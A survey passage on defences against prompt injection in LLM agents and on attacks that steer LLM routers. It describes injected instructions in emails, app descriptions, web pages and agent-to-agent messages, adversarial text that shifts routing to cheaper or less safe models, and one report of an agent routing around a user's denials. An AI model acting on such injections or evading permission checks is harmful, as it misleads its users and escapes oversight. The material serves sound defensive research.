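A plan written in advance can't cover a task whose next step depends on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls would solve it whatever the data, and data dependent otherwise. By their count, only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data dependent, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. CaMeL can handle some data-dependent tasks by writing a branch for each expected outcome. It has more trouble with requests to read a file and follow its instructions, which are common among the banking tasks.

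FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, goes back to choosing one action at a time but controls what the planning model sees. Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. In a detailed version of the scheme, the integrity label lists everyone who may have written the data, and the confidentiality label lists everyone allowed to read it. When the agent combines two documents, the result's integrity label lists the possible writers of either document, and its confidentiality label lists only the people allowed to read both. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Cal may read the other, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

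If a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES puts it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. Trusted fields in the same result stay visible, so the model may receive an email's date but not its text. The planning model can then query a quarantined model about the hidden text and, where necessary, restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list.

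Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns yes or no. The planning model reads that answer and, if it is yes, has the meeting details put into another variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents.

Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can reasonably accept such an answer in a consequential action, because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. That seems right, but anyone who can email the user can still make the answer yes, and in Rajani and colleagues' small language one such bit was enough to decide what a deputy did with its own authority. A false calendar entry does little harm, but Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting,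 sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. The sender of a message would then pick which of the user's powers the agent exercises. Accepting the answer is an endorsement, and its safety depends on whether every option on the list is one the sender could be allowed to choose.

The formal guarantee is similarly limited. Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks stop secret data from flowing directly into places an outsider can see. The proof does not cover what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent called, or in what order. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read something secret, which they judged too restrictive.

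In the AgentDojo tests, one kind of attack succeeded 152 times against the basic agent, after Costa and colleagues removed the cases that the benchmark misjudged. It succeeded 21 times against FIDES with the policy checks off and never with them on. With the checks on, FIDES completed 59.0% of the workspace tasks, 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, well above the basic agent under the same policies. It did worse than the basic agent on travel, with 41.0% against 73.0%, largely because GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score to 68%. The tested version did not restrict the form of the quarantined model's answers, so the results don't show how safe it is to rely on a yes-or-no answer from that model.

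*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) leaves the endorsement to the user. Its system also has a trusted agent, which sees placeholders instead of untrusted data, and an untrusted agent, which reads the data. The two log in to outside services with different access tokens. By default the untrusted agent's token permits nothing, although developers can let the agent use harmless tools such as web search. An email service will refuse a token that lacks permission to send, so the limit doesn't depend only on the agent software.

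The system shows the user untrusted data and its source and asks for approval before the trusted agent uses the data in an action that the untrusted agent could not take. It does the same before the trusted agent follows untrusted instructions. For example, if the user asks the agent to install a program, it may find an installation guide on the web, which may come from an attacker's copy of the project. If the user approves the guide, it enters the trusted agent's context as if the user had written it.

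On AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues' agent had a combined score of 55.67% for completing tasks while resisting attacks, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent, and no attack succeeded against it. These results are weak evidence of how well real users would decide. Kim and colleagues describe the user as a non-expert in security who may not know which tool calls are safe, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If the user chooses to always trust a source, text that an attacker later adds to it may also go through without the user being asked.

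### Limits that a compiler can check

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses capabilities in Hardy's sense. (CaMeL's developers use the word for the labels attached to values.) In TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala and can access files, the network or other programs only through capabilities. The type of each piece of code lists the capabilities it can use. A compiler checks these lists before anything runs and rejects a program that uses a capability it has not declared.

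The lists let an agent work on secrets it must not reveal. Suppose a user wants to compare confidential contracts. The contracts reach the agent's program in a sealed container, and the program can apply a function to the contents only if that function holds no capabilities. Such a function can compare two contracts but cannot write a file or send a message, and its result stays in a container. For work that requires understanding the text, the program can pass the container to a separate, trusted model. If the agent prints the result, the user sees the text and the agent sees asterisks.

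Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 131 trials each, in which hidden instructions or the user's own request tried to extract secrets. With the secrets in containers, neither model revealed any. With the secrets in plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 protected them in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax did much worse when the request itself was malicious, revealing secrets in 8 of those 11 trials. Writing programs for a strict compiler did not noticeably reduce the agents' performance. On simulated customer service, three models each did slightly better than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

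Unlike CaMeL, TACIT lets the agent read ordinary untrusted text, even though the text may mislead it. The compiler limits what a misled agent can do, but within those limits the attacker can still influence how the agent uses its capabilities. This is the implicit designation that capabilities failed to stop in Rajani and colleagues' counterexamples. TACIT's containers protect secrets much better than the system protects choices such as which customer's reservation to cancel. Odersky and colleagues also exclude timing leaks, as when a function takes longer if a secret has a certain value, and harm done by outside programs the agent is allowed to start.

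### One plan for each click

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking is a harder case. It can't plan the whole job in advance because it doesn't know what the next page will look like. It also has to find things on a screen that an attacker may partly control.

In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the second problem on a version of CaMeL adapted to screens. Asked to upvote a forum post, the system wrote a sound plan, then called a model to find the upvote button in an image of the page. Content planted on the page led that model to return the coordinates of a different post's downvote button, and in 4 of 5 runs the agent clicked it. The attack changed only the coordinates and left the plan and its sequence of steps intact.

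The Secure-CUA system writes a small new program for every action. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the agent to copy a customer's review into the description field of a product page. The system first covers the review and any advertisements with labelled blanks. A planning model looks at the covered page and commits to a program that types the review's text into the description field. A quarantined model then reads the review, and the interpreter stores the text under a placeholder. Another model locates the description field on the covered page, where no advertisement can mislead it, and the system then inserts the text. If the review contains a request to change the product's title, the system types that request into the description as text.

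Replanning at every step recovers nearly all the tasks that a fixed plan loses. On 400 tasks across four websites, with three models, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% on average, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the adapted CaMeL. Results varied widely, from a gain of 20.4 percentage points with Gemini 3.8 Flash on one site to a loss of 13.4 points in one setting with Claude Opus 5. Secure-CUA also took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. None of these runs included an attacker. For security, Choudhary and colleagues rely on a proof that assumes the system has covered everything an attacker controls.

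### When the planner reads something hostile

CaMeL's planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions before it writes a plan. CaMeL's guarantee, like that of FIDES, assumes that both are trustworthy, but an attacker can supply either one.

IsolateGPT, an earlier design for assistants that use apps from many developers, runs each app in its own compartment with its own language model, and routes all communication between apps through a central hub. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hub chooses among the apps. A planning model reads the user's request and every app's description, then lists the apps that may take part. A second model in the hub calls them one at a time, reading each app's output before deciding what to do next.

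Li and colleagues tested this with two invented taxi apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, and a user who wanted to know the fare for a journey. QuickRide's developer, the attacker, used the app's description to instruct the planner to leave out MetroHail. The planner did so, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare without learning that another app could have answered. The attack worked without breaching the compartments or touching MetroHail's data or code, because it influenced the planner, which decided which compartments to open.

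In a second attack, QuickRide returned text that led the hub's model to report an inflated fare for MetroHail alongside a normal fare for QuickRide. In a third, an app's output caused the hub to stop before it had called the other app, and the user received a vague error message. Kim and colleagues criticise IsolateGPT because an untrusted agent can compromise the trusted one in this way, through the results it returns.

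ACE, the replacement that Li and colleagues designed, writes its plan without knowing which apps the user has installed. From the request alone, a planning model writes a program that uses hypothetical apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. Another stage then matches these to installed apps. A model judges each pairing of a hypothetical app with an installed one separately, so it doesn't see QuickRide's description when it decides whether MetroHail matches. If several apps qualify, the system favours a plan that needs fewer permissions, and otherwise picks at random. Before running the plan, it checks that no private data would reach an app without clearance for it. During the run, the apps' outputs remain plain data that no planning model reads.

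ACE never called the attacker's app in 1,054 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a compromised app tries to get the system to do so. It also stopped all three attacks on IsolateGPT. With the best pair of models, it answered 75.2% of the requests correctly. Most of its failures occurred because it could not match an imaginary app to the right real one.

ACE reduces the influence of an app's description but does not remove it. QuickRide can no longer exclude a rival, but its developer still writes the text that determines whether it matches, and can improve its chances by requesting few permissions. A developer who lies about an app's function could therefore get it included in the plan, but the app would run with only the permissions and data that the plan gives it.

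The user's request becomes untrustworthy when the user is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications over Slack. The orchestrator planned to get the records from a database agent, have a quarantined model summarise them, and pass the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outsider. The instruction didn't change the first two agents' plans. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole sentence as its user's request and added an email to its plan.

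This failure accounts for every attack that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it can occur in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if even one tool returns untrusted data. In their fix, which resembles a parameterised query, an agent sends its instruction and its data to the next agent separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its provenance labels, so a policy can still apply to it later. No attack succeeded after this change, which lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by about 3 percentage points on top of the drop CaMeL had already caused. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an approved plan runs, but they do not define this as a violation.

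### Who decides what counts as trusted

All of these designs need someone to label which data an attacker could have written, and the guarantees hold only if the labels are right. Choudhary and colleagues wrote rules by hand for the parts of each website. ACE's users have to label every source of information, including their own requests, and if they forget one, the system won't detect a leak from it. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline for an experiment, but the operator of a real system has no list of future attacks.

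One FIDES banking run shows how a wrong label can go unnoticed. The user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions as untrusted but left their dates and amounts visible as trusted data. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because nothing labeled untrusted had entered the conversation. But whoever sends a payment usually chooses its amount as well as its description, so an attacker might have triggered the change by sending a large payment.

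Labels can also be too coarse. In another task, the user wanted a password-reset link from the inbox, and the agent returned the wrong one because all email text had the same untrusted label, regardless of sender. Finer labels would help, and some can come from outside the model. For instance, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a policy could accept links only from certain addresses.

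Costa and colleagues mention that lost work can also be recovered by running a document through a prompt-injection detector and marking it as trusted if it passes. They caution that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The detector has to read the document to classify it, so an attacker who can get a document past it also gains the privileges that come with the trusted label.

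## Permission policies written and updated by a language model

CaMeL and similar designs keep untrusted text away from the planning model, so they do badly on tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Other designs let the agent read untrusted text, or at least react to it, and check each tool call against a policy before the call runs. Ordinary software can check the calls, but writing a policy that fits the task is harder, and several designs use a language model to write it.

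### One policy for every task

An administrator who writes a single policy for all tasks has to guess what users will ask for. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that sends email. An agent needs the tool to send Alice an update, but not to summarize the user's unread messages. If the tool is available during the summary, anyone who has written to the user could exploit it to extract private data.

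In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) compared fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks. With no policy, their agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. With a policy that forbade all changes, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. With a policy that forbade only deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, but the policy didn't stop it from forwarding email inappropriately on another employee's instructions.

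Commercial products have tended to grant too many permissions. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniScope* that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when its tools needed 32. The extra permissions allowed changing and deleting email, although the interface offered only reading.

### Conseca and the request alone

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has declared trusted. In the prototype, that context includes the date, email addresses, and the names of files and folders, but not the text of any email.

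For each command, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what pattern its arguments must match, and the reason for the rule. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work email, the policy might allow messages from Alice to addresses at her company with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid deletion. Ordinary code compares each command with these patterns. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

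With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as under the permissive fixed policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out any request in the urgent emails.

The main limit of the design, as that exception suggests, is that a model can't predict which actions the emails will legitimately require if it can't read them. Developers can declare more of the context trusted, but this gives attackers more places to put instructions, since even an email address can be long enough to contain one.

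Conseca also judges each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that an agent influenced by an attacker could anticipate the policy and combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this gap and give the example of flooding an inbox with emails that may each be harmless on their own.

### Progent and the policy update

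Progent allows the policy to change as the agent learns more. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. In simplified form, two rules might be:

```
allow  read_emails     when recent = 20
allow  send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

The checker applies "forbid" rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. By default, a refusal returns an error message so that the agent can continue another way, but it can also end the run or bring in the user.

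Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week":

1. A language model reads the request and the list of tools, and writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account.
3. A model decides whether the search might call for a policy update. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
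4. If it decides that an update may be needed, a model reads the result as well and proposes a new policy. This one adds tools for reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
5. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. The new one allows more, so it needs approval.
6. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. The new policy allows less, so it takes effect automatically.

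Untrusted text reaches the selector at step 4. If a recent email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, it may trick the model into proposing a rule that allows this. The solver will still classify the proposal as an expansion, which the user or a preset rule can refuse.

### Updates that narrow and updates that widen

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

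```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Any other change is an expansion, even if it removes a hundred permissions and adds one. The solver checks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, regardless of the model's input. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

An attacker may still influence how the model narrows a policy. Suppose the policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, and hostile text leads the model to restrict messages to the attacker's account. The new policy allows only a subset of the calls the old one allowed, so Progent accepts it without approval. The change permits no call that the old policy refused, but the agent can no longer message anyone else.

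On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 2.5% with only the first policy. With updates on and every expansion approved automatically, the rate was 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that updates also improved task completion over the first policy alone. Only 6% of updates were expansions, and refusing them all made the agent slightly safer.

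Manual review brought the attack rate to zero, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject, for instance, a rule allowing payments to anyone. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

### MiniScope and computed permissions

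MiniScope does not let the language model choose permissions. It relies on OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail already define for outside applications. MiniScope places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the second includes every operation in the first.

In MiniScope, the agent submits a plan listing its intended calls, and a solver finds the lowest-weight set of scopes that covers them. A scope's weight depends on how many operations it allows. A solver is needed because several scopes may permit the same operation, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. (*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the lowest-weight set is unique.) If the plan needs a scope that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user to allow it always, once, for the session or not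 at all.

Zhu and colleagues had five language models choose scopes from the same information. The models did worse than the solver, allowing up to 2.19 times as many operations on average. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

The solver minimises permissions for the plan it receives, but an agent that has read a hostile email may submit a bad plan. If the email leads the agent to add a deletion, the user will see a request for permission to delete, unless an earlier grant covers it. MiniScope does not check arguments, so it can't stop an attacker from changing the recipient of a permitted message.

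### Trident and changes only the user can request

*Trident* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it makes the agent grant itself new permissions, for example by influencing a policy update. Its system keeps CaMeL's division between a planning model and a quarantined model, which it calls the data model, and adds a policy model. The policy model receives the user's request, the tool definitions and a root policy written by an administrator. It never receives tool outputs or the planning model's proposals.

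The root policy applies to every task, and neither the agent nor the user can override it. Within the root policy's limits, the policy model writes a ceiling for the current task and a narrower initial policy. It can also select templates, which are rules with blanks to fill in later. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, a reference monitor checks that every permitted way of filling the blanks stays below the ceiling.

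Filling a blank makes new calls available, but it needs no approval because the monitor has already checked all of those calls. The user must initiate any other change to the policy. The policy model drafts an amendment from the user's own words, the monitor checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms the final version. The amendment expires when the task ends. Users can also approve a single call without changing the policy.

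The planning model still needs some information from the data. It sends the data model queries with a fixed set of possible answers, and the monitor deducts log₂ n bits from a budget for each answer chosen from n options. With a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as a refused call, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions. This bound has a computer-checked proof.

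This bound was loose in practice. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, and even 24 bits allow more than 16 million sequences. The budgets were too large to stop anything in the main tests, so *Trident* attributes its results to the hidden text, the policies and user review. It also concedes that one bit can select a harmful action if the policy allows that action, as the program with the attacker's flag showed.

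The researchers built a benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to the content containing the attack. These are the results with GPT-4.1 when attacks were present:

| Design | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding if the user approves everything | Attacks succeeding if the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
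| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | n/a | n/a |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 11.9% | 2.09 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.91 |

Progent did much worse here than on AgentDojo, where far fewer tasks depend on data in this way. Even a careful reviewer could not stop all the attacks on it, because some succeeded without any request that named the attacker's target. Trident's designers also created the benchmark, and they deliberately avoided the newest models, which resist many of these attacks unaided. Trident did not lead in every comparison. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version of FIDES that asks for approvals completed 75.2% of tasks, while Trident completed 64.4%.

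### Paying an invoice

Suppose the user's manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in it. The request doesn't name the caterer. An attacker has added a line to the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed.

Conseca's policy model can't read the email, so it can't specify the recipient of the payment. If the developer has included a trusted list of vendors' accounts, the policy can limit payments to those accounts. Otherwise, the policy must either forbid the payment or allow payment to any recipient. The prototype blocks forbidden calls without asking the user, though a developer can have the user approve the whole policy at the start.

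With Progent, the outcome depends on the first policy. If that policy allows no payments, the model reads the email and proposes a rule allowing payments to the account it finds there, possibly the attacker's. This rule expands the policy, so Progent asks for approval. But the first policy may already allow payments to any account, since the user asked for a payment. Restricting payments to the attacker's account would then narrow the policy, so the change would take effect without approval. An administrator can prevent this with a permanent rule limiting payments to known accounts.

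MiniScope would ask the user whether the agent may make payments, unless the user had already agreed. The question would describe the permission but not the payee, and once the user agreed, the agent could pay any account.

Trident's template allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account taken from the company's vendor records. The data model reports that the email contains an invoice (one bit) and which of three vendors sent it (about 1.58 bits). The agent looks up that vendor, and the monitor fills in the account from the record. The monitor blocks any payment to the account in the email, and the user can't override this. The correct payment needs no approval, but a second payment to the same vendor for a small damage fee would need it.

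An attacker could still use a false email to select the wrong vendor or inflate the amount up to the cap. Trident's strictness can also block legitimate payments. If the caterer is new and has no vendor record, the agent can't pay until an administrator changes the root policy.

*Trident* includes a recorded test of a similar case. The user told the agent to use the supplier's usual account from past transactions, but a note in the supplier's offer named a different one. Each system was run three times. The undefended agent paid the attacker in all three runs, and Progent, with all updates approved, did so in two. CaMeL never completed the task. Trident paid the right supplier in all three runs, asking for one approval in two of them.

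### When approval becomes routine

Progent, MiniScope and Trident all prompt the user at some point, and people who see many requests may stop reading them. The best evidence comes from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that figure alone proves little because most of those requests are probably harmless.

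Anthropic was arguing for its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, other evidence supports the finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effect clear.

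Letting users write the policy themselves may not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. One group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw 10.9 requests, compared with 18.0 for people asked to approve every action, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and a person had approved 133 of the 148 improper actions that went ahead.

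Designers have mostly responded by asking users for approval less often. Progent doesn't require approval for updates that narrow permissions, and MiniScope groups operations because Zhu and colleagues feared that detailed questions would lead users to approve everything. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. Fewer questions should help, since Anthropic's testers did worse as a session went on, but even early on they missed about five in six dangerous commands.

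Limiting what an approval can do seems more reliable. Trident shows the user the exact call, marks untrusted content and permits that call once, within the root policy. If users approved everything, attacks in the main ReplanInject tests would succeed in at most 4.8% of runs with any of the four models. The strongest attack designed against Trident reached 10.0%. The paper estimates that the attack success rate would be at most 0.6% if users wrongly approved one dangerous request in ten, but Anthropic's testers approved more than eight in ten.

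Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) denied several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limit. Trident's monitor applies the same policy to whatever the agent tries next. But when the policy leaves a decision to the user, seeing the exact call may not be enough. A user who doesn't recognize an account number may have to phone the caterer to find out whose it is.

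## Attacks that steer the choice of model

Permission policies control what an agent may do, but in many services a router has already read the request and chosen which model will handle it, usually to save money. The router is a selector because text from the public influences its choice, and models can differ in safeguards as well as price.

Routing is now a large business. The routing service OpenRouter reports more than 10 million users, over 500 models and more than 300 trillion tokens a month, according to *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

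### A score and a threshold

The simplest routers choose between a strong model, which costs more, and a weak one, which costs less. For a request x, the rule is:

```
if S(x) < τ
   then send x to the weak model
   else send x to the strong model
```

S is a scoring function that estimates how much the request needs the strong model, and τ is a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator scores a sample of typical requests and picks the value that sends the desired share of them, perhaps half, to the strong model. That share holds only while real requests resemble the sample. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) applied a threshold based on general chat to two sets of exam-style questions, and about 98% of the questions went to the strong model.

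Scoring has to be much cheaper than running the strong model, or routing would save no money. Shafran and colleagues studied four scoring functions from RouteLLM, an open-source project that trained them on comparisons of different models' answers. One looks up similar past questions and checks which model did better on them. Another uses matrix factorisation, which represents models and questions as lists of numbers and learns which models suit which questions. The other two are language models retrained for scoring, the small BERT and the larger Llama-3-8B, which rates a question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

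### Control plane integrity

In networking, the control plane is the part of a system that decides where traffic goes. Shafran and colleagues apply the term to software that coordinates several language models. Such software has *control plane integrity* if hostile requests cannot subvert its decisions about which models to use.

To make this precise, the operator states a policy for a whole series of requests. In the main example, at most a fraction ε of them may reach the strong model. If there are q requests, and I(j) is 1 when request j goes to the strong model and 0 otherwise, the policy is:

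```
( I(1) + I(2) + ... + I(q) ) / q  ≤  ε
```

An attack succeeds if it makes this statement false. For example, if ε is 0.5, an attacker who gets 60 of 100 requests sent to the strong model has broken the policy.

The formula limits the total but not who benefits from it. If 40 of the 100 requests would have gone to the strong model and an attacker moves five more there, the attacker gets better answers and the policy still holds. A customer who asks only difficult questions could break the policy without manipulating the router. Shafran and colleagues also give an informal version, in which a hostile user cannot influence routing decisions at all. No router that reads requests can literally meet that standard, because every user influences the decision through the difficulty of their questions.

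An attacker might want to run up the operator's bill or get better answers than they paid for. If an application charges X dollars per question because it expects to use the weak model for most of them, and the strong model costs Y dollars per question when used directly, a user who always reaches the strong model saves Y − X dollars per question.

An attacker who steers the router wants the strong model to answer normally and only needs to change which model receives the question. This differs from tricking a model into producing forbidden text, so making the answering models more robust does not protect the router. The two attacks can still work together, since a request may get past one model more easily than another.

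### Moving questions to the strong model

In their main experiment, Shafran and colleagues added a short piece of text to each question, using the same text whatever the question was. They set the thresholds so that roughly half of the unaltered questions would go to each model, then measured how many of those bound for the weak model went to the strong one instead. They used 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. When the attacker knew the router's scoring function, these were the average shares moved:

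| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past questions | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model rating difficulty | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No question moved the other way. Telling the router to treat a question as difficult did not work well, so the successful additions were not ordinary prompt injections, and the routers misjudged the text without following any instruction in it.

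The answering models mostly ignored the added text. Occasionally one remarked that part of the question looked jumbled but still answered it. On the mathematics problems, where the strong model was much better, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%.

The attack also worked, though less reliably, when the attacker had access only to a router other than the target. With text tailored to each question, the share moved ranged from 11% to 100% across 36 combinations of routers and question sets, with a median of 74%. The two lowest figures were for matrix factorisation on MMLU.

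Results on commercial services varied more. On Unify, the additions moved 79% to 91% of the questions bound for the weak model to the strong one and multiplied the bill by about 1.7. NotDiamond already sent 82% of unaltered questions to the strong model, and the additions moved only 15% to 21% of the rest. Without the additions, OpenRouter sent almost every question to a cheap Llama model. Nine of the 40 additions moved all of those questions to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, and the others had no effect.

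These tests used models and services from 2024, so the commercial figures are weak evidence about today's routers. Later work confirmed the weakness in the same four open routers but did not settle which design is safest. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) write that routers built on trained neural networks are easier to attack than those that only look up similar questions. In the table above, however, the similarity router lost at least 90% of the questions in every set.

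Shafran and colleagues found no satisfactory defence. A filter for unnatural text caught 97% of the altered questions sent to one router while flagging 3% of normal ones. When the attacker altered the questions to evade the filter, the filter caught none at the same setting. Having a language model inspect or rephrase every question could cost as much as the router saves. An operator could also watch for users who reach the strong model unusually often, but some may just have hard questions, and an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

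### Cost, quality and safety

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims an attacker may have. In *cost escalation*, the attacker sends easy questions to the strong model. In *quality hijacking*, the attacker sends hard questions to the weak model, so that users get worse answers. In *safety bypass*, the attacker sends harmful requests to a model less likely to refuse them. Safety bypass requires only an ordinary account, but for the other two aims the paper assumes that the attacker can intercept and alter other people's requests. Someone who can do that could do plenty of other damage, such as rewriting the question.

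Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Attackers who could see the router's scores moved between 86% and 99% of the mathematics problems that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one. Attackers who knew nothing about the router moved between 41% and 90%. Moving problems to the weak model was less reliable, with success rates between 10% and 95% for attackers who could see the scores. The researchers suggest that adding text tends to make a request look more complex, which works against an attacker who wants it to look simple.

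For safety bypass, they used 250 prompts based on 50 harmful questions, most of them reworded in ways meant to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these prompts and Mixtral to 76.0%. With a router in front of the two models, and an attacker who could see its scores, the results were:

| Router | GPT-4o-bound prompts moved to Mixtral | Harmful answers before the attack | Harmful answers after it |
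|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past questions | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Matrix factorisation | 92.4% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| BERT classifier | 23.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Language model rating difficulty | 8.7% | 40.4% | 39.5% |

Even without an attack, routing raised the share of harmful answers by 30 to 35 percentage points over using GPT-4o for everything. The most successful attack added another 31 points. The size of the first increase reflects the test's routing threshold, which sent half of the test prompts to each model.

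The defence, RerouteGuard, is a small classifier that checks each request before it reaches the router. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained it to judge whether two requests are of the same kind, both ordinary or both manipulated. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest manipulation. This takes about nine milliseconds.

RerouteGuard caught almost every manipulated request in the main tests. The paper reports an average false alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. RerouteGuard also blocked about 4% of a separate set of difficult but legitimate questions, the kind for which the operator pays for a strong model. Combining the four routers' votes did not work as an alternative, because the same additions misled them all.

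The main tests used attacks from the same three methods that produced the training examples. In a further test, attackers adapted to the detector. Those who could see only the detector's and router's scores never succeeded, but those with full knowledge of both systems still rerouted 26% to 32% of requests. All these tests measured cost escalation on ordinary questions, so they don't show how well RerouteGuard would stop harmful requests from reaching Mixtral.

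### When the models have different privileges

When the models behind a router differ in their safeguards, tools or data, the router is also choosing privileges, much as an orchestrator does when it picks a sub-agent. If the models differ only in price and quality, a wrong choice wastes money or produces a poor answer. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the router works from the same untrusted input as the agent, and that a compromised router could send requests to models whose tools are easier to exploit.

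Ordinary cost routers can send harmful requests to the weaker model even without an attack. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave harmful requests to three RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. The matrix-factorisation router sent only 4% of them to GPT-4o, the BERT router sent 8%, and the language-model router sent 48%, about the same as random routing. GPT-4o refused all of the requests when they were written in plain words, while Mistral-7B complied with every one.

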